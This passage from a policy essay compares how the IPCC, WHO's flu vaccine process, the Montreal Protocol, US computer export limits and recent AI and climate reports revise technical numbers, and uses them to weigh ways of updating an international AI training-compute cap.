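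Some of the IPCC's reasons for broad participation don't apply here. An author from Nepal may know things about Nepal's glaciers that nobody else on the team knows, but training a model takes the same amount of compute anywhere. The panel would still need people who understand different uses and dangers of AI, but it would not need to wait for research from every region before estimating an efficiency gain. But government reviewers would have a heavier burden than in the IPCC, because a new draft would arrive every few months. A small country would benefit more from money for a permanent reviewer than from an eight-week deadline.

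Government commitment is the hardest part of the IPCC process to carry over to compute thresholds. IPCC members can approve a finding without having to act on it, but if a threshold took effect on approval, delegates would be deciding which training runs companies in their own countries could carry out. The figures that governments removed from the summary approved in Berlin might have affected their obligations. A threshold would affect them directly, so governments might object to it too. Delegates who dislike a paragraph can qualify it or move the details elsewhere, but they can do little with a single number except change it, replace it with a wide range or postpone the decision.

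Many governments would have a reason to delay approval. A government with leading AI companies might not want a cap that stops their next model, while one whose companies are behind might fear that a lower cap would stop them from catching up. A military rival might suspect others of training in secret. Some of the best evidence might come from tests that a government refuses to share, and its rivals would be unlikely to accept a number they couldn't check.

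Delay would also loosen a fixed cap. If members left a cap unchanged for as long as the IPCC has argued over its timetable, it would be more than 20 times too loose with a threefold yearly gain and about 170 times with a sixfold one. A government that wanted a loose cap could get one just by blocking a decision.

A cap that falls automatically would take away that advantage, because doing nothing would make the limit stricter. But it would give the same advantage to governments that want a strict limit, which could block a correction if efficiency improved more slowly than the schedule assumed.

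Losing governments' commitment matters less if the panel only reports evidence and a regulator with its own legal powers sets the threshold. Companies in the European Union have to obey the AI Act whether or not every government has endorsed its threshold. But each country would have to enforce an international cap on its own companies and trust the others to do the same. Governments that had no part in setting the cap would find it easier to stop enforcing it, so accepting some delay in return for their agreement is easier to justify for a treaty than for a national law.

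## How do faster expert bodies revise technical limits?

Most faster bodies avoid the slowest part of the IPCC's process by not asking governments to negotiate every new number. Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) choose the strains for the next flu vaccine within a week. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten a limit for every member without waiting for each one to ratify the change. In both cases governments agreed on the procedure beforehand. Quick revisions can still go wrong, as they did when the American government kept raising the threshold in its limits on computer exports while the measure behind it lost its meaning.

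### Flu vaccines: advice that each regulator can reject

Flu viruses keep changing while a given vaccine stays the same, so antibodies from an old vaccine may not recognise a new virus. Virologists call this antigenic drift, and it resembles the drift in a compute threshold.

WHO has formally recommended influenza vaccine strains since 1971, and twice a year since 1998, according to *A Description of the Process of Seasonal and H5N1 Influenza Vaccine Virus* (2007). Its experts meet every February to choose strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter and every September for the southern hemisphere's, whether or not there is cause for alarm. Each hemisphere's recommendation is therefore revised only once a year.

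The experts can decide within a week because laboratories gather the evidence all year. In 2007 the network had 121 national flu centres in 92 countries. It processed 150,000 to 200,000 patient samples a year and sent about 5,000 viruses to WHO's collaborating centres for detailed analysis. Those centres infect ferrets with known strains, collect the ferrets' antibodies and test how well these recognise newer viruses. Laboratories also test blood from vaccinated people. Producing the ferret antibodies takes three to five weeks and the blood studies take up to sixteen, so both have to start before the meeting.

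This also keeps the gap between evidence and publication short. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) came out on 27 February and covers flu detections up to 8 February. The newest virus in its table of tests on A(H3N2), one of the main types of flu, dates from 30 December. Its newest evidence was therefore between three weeks and two months old, compared with six months to a year for the IPCC's 1.5°C report.

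WHO invites the participants, who come mostly from flu laboratories, regulators' laboratories and animal-health bodies, according to WHO (2026). Governments do not approve the text line by line, and the recommendations are only advisory. National or regional regulators decide which strains go into the vaccines sold in their own markets, usually soon afterwards. The European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) followed WHO's by four weeks. Each government therefore keeps a veto over the vaccines sold in its own market but can't hold them up elsewhere.

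For seasonal flu vaccines, the slow part comes after the recommendation. Rockman and Laurie (2025), writing from the point of view of the vaccine manufacturer CSL Seqirus, report in *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations* that the first doses are ready 22 to 26 weeks after the recommendation and that flu usually peaks about three months after that. A virus that spreads during those months can make a recommendation look wrong even if it was sound when made.

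Researchers first reported a new flu variant, subclade K, in October 2025, when pharmacies and clinics already had their vaccines for the northern winter of 2025–26, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Ferret antibodies against the vaccine strain recognised the variant poorly. In February 2026, WHO replaced all three strains in the vaccine.

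The mismatch did less harm than many experts had feared. Canadian researchers found that the vaccine still prevented 37% of subclade K infections that needed medical care. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* put its effectiveness against emergency visits and hospital admissions at 72–75% in children and 32–39% in adults. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* reported a range of 25–45% for all ages across the nine European studies, similar to other seasons.

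WHO could use fresher evidence if it decided later, but manufacturers would then have less time. Rockman and Laurie cite a modelling study of nine northern seasons in which a later decision would have helped in only one. They estimate that waiting another four weeks could shorten the production period from 25 weeks to 15–17. Production would lose more than four weeks because laboratories prepare candidate viruses before the meeting and would have none ready for a strain that emerged at the last minute. The estimate comes from a company that would have to meet the tighter schedule, so it may be pessimistic. But when WHO postponed its choice of one strain by four weeks in 2019, the company's production of that strain was delayed by five to seven weeks.

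An AI regulator could copy the advance preparation. While experts are still reviewing the evidence, its lawyers could draft rules for two or three likely thresholds and notify companies of the range. The legal delay after the decision might then shrink to a few weeks.

Other parts of the flu system would be harder to copy. The evidence on flu comes from patients in every country, and national centres share it voluntarily. A few companies hold most of the evidence on training compute, and they might prefer a looser limit. Vaccine makers have no similar reason to want the wrong strain. A poorly matched vaccine also gives some protection, whereas a compute cap that is too loose gives none against a developer who can build the dangerous model within it.

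The network can also keep working after losing a member. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, but its scientists planned to join the February meeting remotely, and two of the recommended strains came from Missouri and Pennsylvania. If the American scientists had stayed away, laboratories elsewhere could have done much of their work. An AI panel would struggle to replace test results from a country with most of the leading developers.

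### The Montreal Protocol: binding limits without new ratification

WHO's experts can move quickly partly because nobody has to follow their advice. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets binding limits, and governments have kept the power to change them but agreed that no single country can block a change.

Members must assess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. A panel on technology and economics also reports every year, so members can learn that a substitute chemical has become practical without waiting for a full assessment. Based on the assessments, members can adopt two kinds of "adjustment". They can cut the permitted production or consumption of a chemical that the treaty already covers. They can also correct its ozone-depleting potential, which is the amount of ozone a given mass of it destroys relative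 to the same mass of a standard chemical.

The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The *Montreal Protocol* requires members to make every effort to reach consensus but allows a vote as a last resort. Adoption then takes a two-thirds majority, which must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. Even if nobody calls a vote, a country that knows it could lose one has a reason to bargain.

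An adopted adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it. The UN keeps the official treaty records and notifies members of the adjustment, which normally takes effect six months later. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives the dates for a set of cuts that members adopted in Vienna in December 1995. The first and third dates below follow from the six-month rules.

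| Step | Date | Months since first step |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to circulate the proposals | 5 June 1995 | 0 |
| Adoption in Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 6 |
| Official notice to members | 5 February 1996 | 8 |
| Entry into force | 5 August 1996 | 14 |

The first adjustments took about as long to take effect. Members adopted them in London on 29 June 1990, and they came into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

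Fourteen months is fast for revising a treaty but slow for revising a compute cap. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a cap proposed in June 1995 would have been off by a factor of 8 when it took effect, or by a factor of 25 if efficiency improved sixteenfold a year. Neither figure includes the time experts spent on the assessment before the proposal.

Most of the fourteen months is notice, which gives governments time to consult and companies time to adapt. The members of a compute treaty could agree on shorter periods at the start. They probably could not cut them to days, since even a willing government needs time to change its own rules.

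At the same Vienna meeting, members lowered the ozone-depleting potential assigned to methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. A hundred tonnes then counted as 60 units instead of 70. But the treaty set each country's limit relative to its own past use, and the new factor lowered the figure for past use too. The correction therefore hardly changed how much methyl bromide anyone could use, which must have made it easier to accept. A compute threshold is an absolute number, so a similar correction to the way regulators count FLOP would tighten or loosen it for everyone.

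To control a new chemical or add a new kind of duty, members need an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In September 1997, members adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting in Montreal. The adjustments were to take effect six months after the notice, according to the United Nations. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), which banned imports of methyl bromide from countries outside the treaty, needed ratifications before it could take effect.

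A compute treaty would face the same division. Members could lower the cap through an adjustment, but they might need an amendment to start counting the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate long answers for users. Developers who wanted to avoid the cap would have good reason to look for methods that only an amendment could cover.

The best-known failure of the ozone controls came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foaming agent, had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Lowering the limit faster would not have helped, because the permitted amount was already close to zero. Scientists found the problem because CFC-11 mixes into the air and instruments far away can measure it. Inspectors looking for an illegal training run would have to rely on chip records,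 electricity use or someone inside the company.

The treaty also addressed an easier problem. Each cut in ozone-depleting chemicals stays useful, and after a few cuts the limit reaches zero and needs no more revision. A compute cap has to keep falling for as long as methods improve. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, but an AI developer under a falling cap may have nothing comparable to sell. Countries with leading AI companies might also refuse to join a treaty in which other countries could outvote them.

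### A computing limit that kept rising

The United States has revised a legal limit on computing power before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers that other countries might use for weapons design or code-breaking. The government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. MTOPS is a rate for one machine, whereas training compute is the total number of operations in a training run.

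A January 1996 policy sorted countries into four tiers. The third contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Congress's defence act for 1998 required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling these countries a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, so that officials could demand a licence. The president could raise that level but had to send Congress a report justifying the change and then wait 180 days.

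| Level for third-tier countries (MTOPS) | When |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Defence act for 1998 |
| 6,500 | In force January 2000 |
| 12,500 | Due in force August 2000 |
| 28,000 | Due in force February 2001 |
| 85,000 | Announced January 2001 |
| 190,000 | Announced January 2002 |

The first four figures are notification levels and the last two are licensing thresholds, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the level rose 95-fold in a little over four years, or about threefold a year. That matches the slow case for efficiency gains in AI training, although faster hardware drove the change here. Ordinary business computers kept reaching the limit, and companies did not want to apply for permission to export them. A single Nvidia A100 chip, released in 2020, is roughly a thousand times faster than the 2002 limit.

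The president still revised the limit often, but the waiting period made the reviews overlap. The 12,500 level was due to take effect in August 2000, and on 31 August he sent Congress his reasons for the next increase. The Commerce Department published the new rule on 13 October, and the higher level could take effect on 27 February 2001. By then he had already announced another increase. Each increase went ahead without a vote if Congress did nothing, much as changes to the EU's compute threshold take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

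The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the policy repeatedly for Congress and was critical of it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 increase, for which the government had relied on a Stanford University study. A companion GAO report explained that MTOPS measures a computer's theoretical speed, not how well it performs a particular task. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reviewed the increase announced in July 1999 and found that the government's justification had not fully met Congress's reporting requirements.

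The most damaging criticism came in December 2000, when GAO reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines, while a foreign government could link many slower ones and exceed the limit. Revising the number could not fix this, because a higher limit would have let more powerful machines through, and a limit low enough to stop the linking would have covered computers on sale everywhere. GAO later called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure.

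The January 2002 increase also drew criticism. Officials had argued that machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market early that year, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the official report focused on the availability of fast computers, and called for a more thorough analysis. Availability matters because banning something anyone can get elsewhere achieves little, but it doesn't show what a rival could do with the machine. The government changed the limit at least five times before it replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

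Compute thresholds have a similar weakness because developers can reach the same capability through distillation or longer reasoning. Even a regulator who revised the threshold every three months would have to keep checking whether training compute still predicted what models could do.

The export limits are a poor guide to how willingly a government would *lower* a threshold. Computer makers wanted all of these increases, but a regulator who cut a training cap to keep up with better methods would burden the same sort of companies. The export decisions were also national, so the president had to wait for Congress but didn't need to persuade China or Russia. An international cap would depend on countries with very different interests.

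### AI reports that governments advise on

The International AI Safety Report comes out much more often than an IPCC assessment. Its editors published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter "Key Updates" in between, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. They had not planned to rely on a yearly report alone for long. They wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models were a recent development when the first report appeared, and that millions of people were using them daily by the time of the first update.

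Governments take part by nominating experts. The first report had 100 contributors, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These representatives sit on a panel that advises the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and comments on drafts but can't require changes. International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that the panel gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Australia's representative on the 2026 panel was Liming Zhu, a research director at the country's national science agency.

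The arrangement saves time, and the report has no legal effect that would give governments a reason to fight over the wording. But the arrangement doesn't ensure that every number in the report is recent. The two updates came out only 41 days apart, but the first dealt mainly with capabilities and the second with safeguards and risk management. Readers who wanted a new estimate of training efficiency had to wait about a year for the next full report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* then gave a range from a study published in 2024, so the evidence for this number was still around two years old, even though the report's revision interval had become much shorter.

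The UN's scientific panel on AI has less of a record. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with a strictly scientific and non-political mandate. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), its task is to document where scientists agree and disagree. It does not regulate anything, and its members write the report themselves instead of drafting it for governments to approve.

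The panel times its yearly reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments and others. Its preliminary report appeared five days before the first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The second dialogue is due in New York only ten months later, in May 2027, according to Fudan University (2026). At the report's launch, the Secretary-General stressed that it was preliminary and that the panel would keep working as the technology changed, according to the United Nations (2026).

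The panel has produced only one preliminary report and has not yet revised a finding, so it is too early to say it has failed. The dialogue gives it a firm deadline, as the 2018 climate summit did for the IPCC's 1.5°C report. But the panel's 40 members have to revisit all seven broad areas of the preliminary report every year, which may leave them little time to study how much compute a single capability requires.

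Neither body has had to publish a number that determines which models a company can train. If one of them did, governments might demand a vote on the text or nominate people who would defend their countries' companies. The speed of these reports is therefore weak evidence that independent experts could set an international cap as quickly.

### Yearly climate figures from an IPCC method

While governments argue about the next IPCC assessment, an international group of climate scientists has recalculated emissions, temperatures and other key measures from the sixth assessment cycle every year since 2023. Forster, Walsh and colleagues published the fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, on 11 June 2026. It found that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C as of 2025, and projected that warming would pass 1.5°C in about four years.

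The data ran to the end of 2025, so the newest evidence was just over five months old, while the IPCC's volume on physical science was almost five years old.

More than 70 scientists, including IPCC authors, from 56 institutions worked on the 2026 edition, according to EU Reporter. Science Media Centre's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25* explains that they follow the methods of the IPCC volume as closely as they can. This avoids repeating a long argument about how to define human-caused warming or which temperature records to use, and it lets readers compare the new figures with the old ones. The group applies existing methods to new data, whereas an IPCC Technical Paper can contain new analysis but only of evidence that the panel has already assessed.

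The figures appear in a scientific journal, and no government approves them. A negotiator can therefore ignore them more easily than a summary that her own government has accepted. They have no legal effect, but anyone can use them to show that a number in an official text is out of date.

The weak point is the supply of measurements. Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten some of the ocean and satellite observations they need. From 2026 the European Union's Copernicus climate service pays for producing the report, which gives the group steadier funding, but it can't replace a satellite that another country stops running. The group also relies on an old method, which could become a problem if scientists learned that part of it was wrong. So far that risk has been small, because scientists' understanding of the physics of warming has not changed since 2021.

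In AI, a method would be harder to agree on and would go out of date faster. Reasoning models appeared after researchers had settled on ways of comparing ordinary ones. A group that wanted to publish a yearly figure for training compute would first have to choose among several ways of measuring efficiency gains. If it made that choice on its own, anyone who disliked the result could reject it.

### What governments settle first

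These bodies divide the work between governments and experts in quite different ways.

| Body or rule | What governments settle in advance | What experts can change alone | Who can stop a new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO flu advice | The laboratory network and each regulator's final say | Recommended strains | Each regulator, in its own market |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals covered and how members adjust limits | Assessments, but no limits | More than a third of members voting, or half of either country group |
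| US computer exports | The measure and the waiting period | Nothing | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| International AI Safety Report | Support for the report and nominations to its advisory panel | The text, under the chair | No single government |
| UN panel on AI | Mandate and yearly deadline | The text | No single government |
| Climate indicators | Acceptance of the IPCC report that supplies the method | All the figures | No government, but funders can end the work |

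Experts have the most freedom to revise numbers that have the least legal force. The flu system comes closest to an exception, because regulators have usually followed WHO's advice, but that advice isn't binding. When a new number would bind countries directly, as in the Montreal Protocol, governments have kept the decision for themselves and made it harder for any single government to block.

A compute treaty could give experts more freedom to revise the cap if governments agreed on a formula instead of a number. Suppose the cap were always a tenth of the least training compute with which any tested model had shown a particular dangerous capability. If that minimum were 3 × 10^24 FLOP in March, the cap would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If testers found in September that another developer's model had shown the capability with 10^24 FLOP, the cap would fall to 10^23 FLOP. The experts would have to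 confirm the model's capability and its training compute, but governments wouldn't have to renegotiate.

Delegates would negotiate about the formula, because small details could change the result a great deal. For example, a third developer might train a student model to the same level with 10^23 FLOP, after someone else had used 10^25 FLOP to train the teacher. The cap would drop to 10^22 FLOP if the formula ignored the teacher's compute, but stay at 10^23 if the formula included it. Delegates would work this out before they agreed to anything, and those from countries with large AI companies would try to get the version that suited them.

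A formula moves the political argument to an earlier stage. That is still worth doing, because governments would argue once every few years instead of at each revision, and experts could update the number in between. Governments might also find it easier to agree before they knew which companies the next update would affect. The experts would need access to developers' records and models, which governments would have to guarantee in the agreement that sets the formula.

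The export controls are a reason to set a date for reviewing the formula as well. Officials kept using MTOPS for years after their own auditors had rejected it, partly because raising a number was easier than replacing the measure. Under a compute treaty, the experts could have the right to call an early review if the measure stopped working, for example if models trained well below the cap kept passing the test for the dangerous capability. Governments would still have to agree on the replacement. Until they did, the experts could keep lowering the number under the old formula, even though they knew it missed some of the models it should catch.
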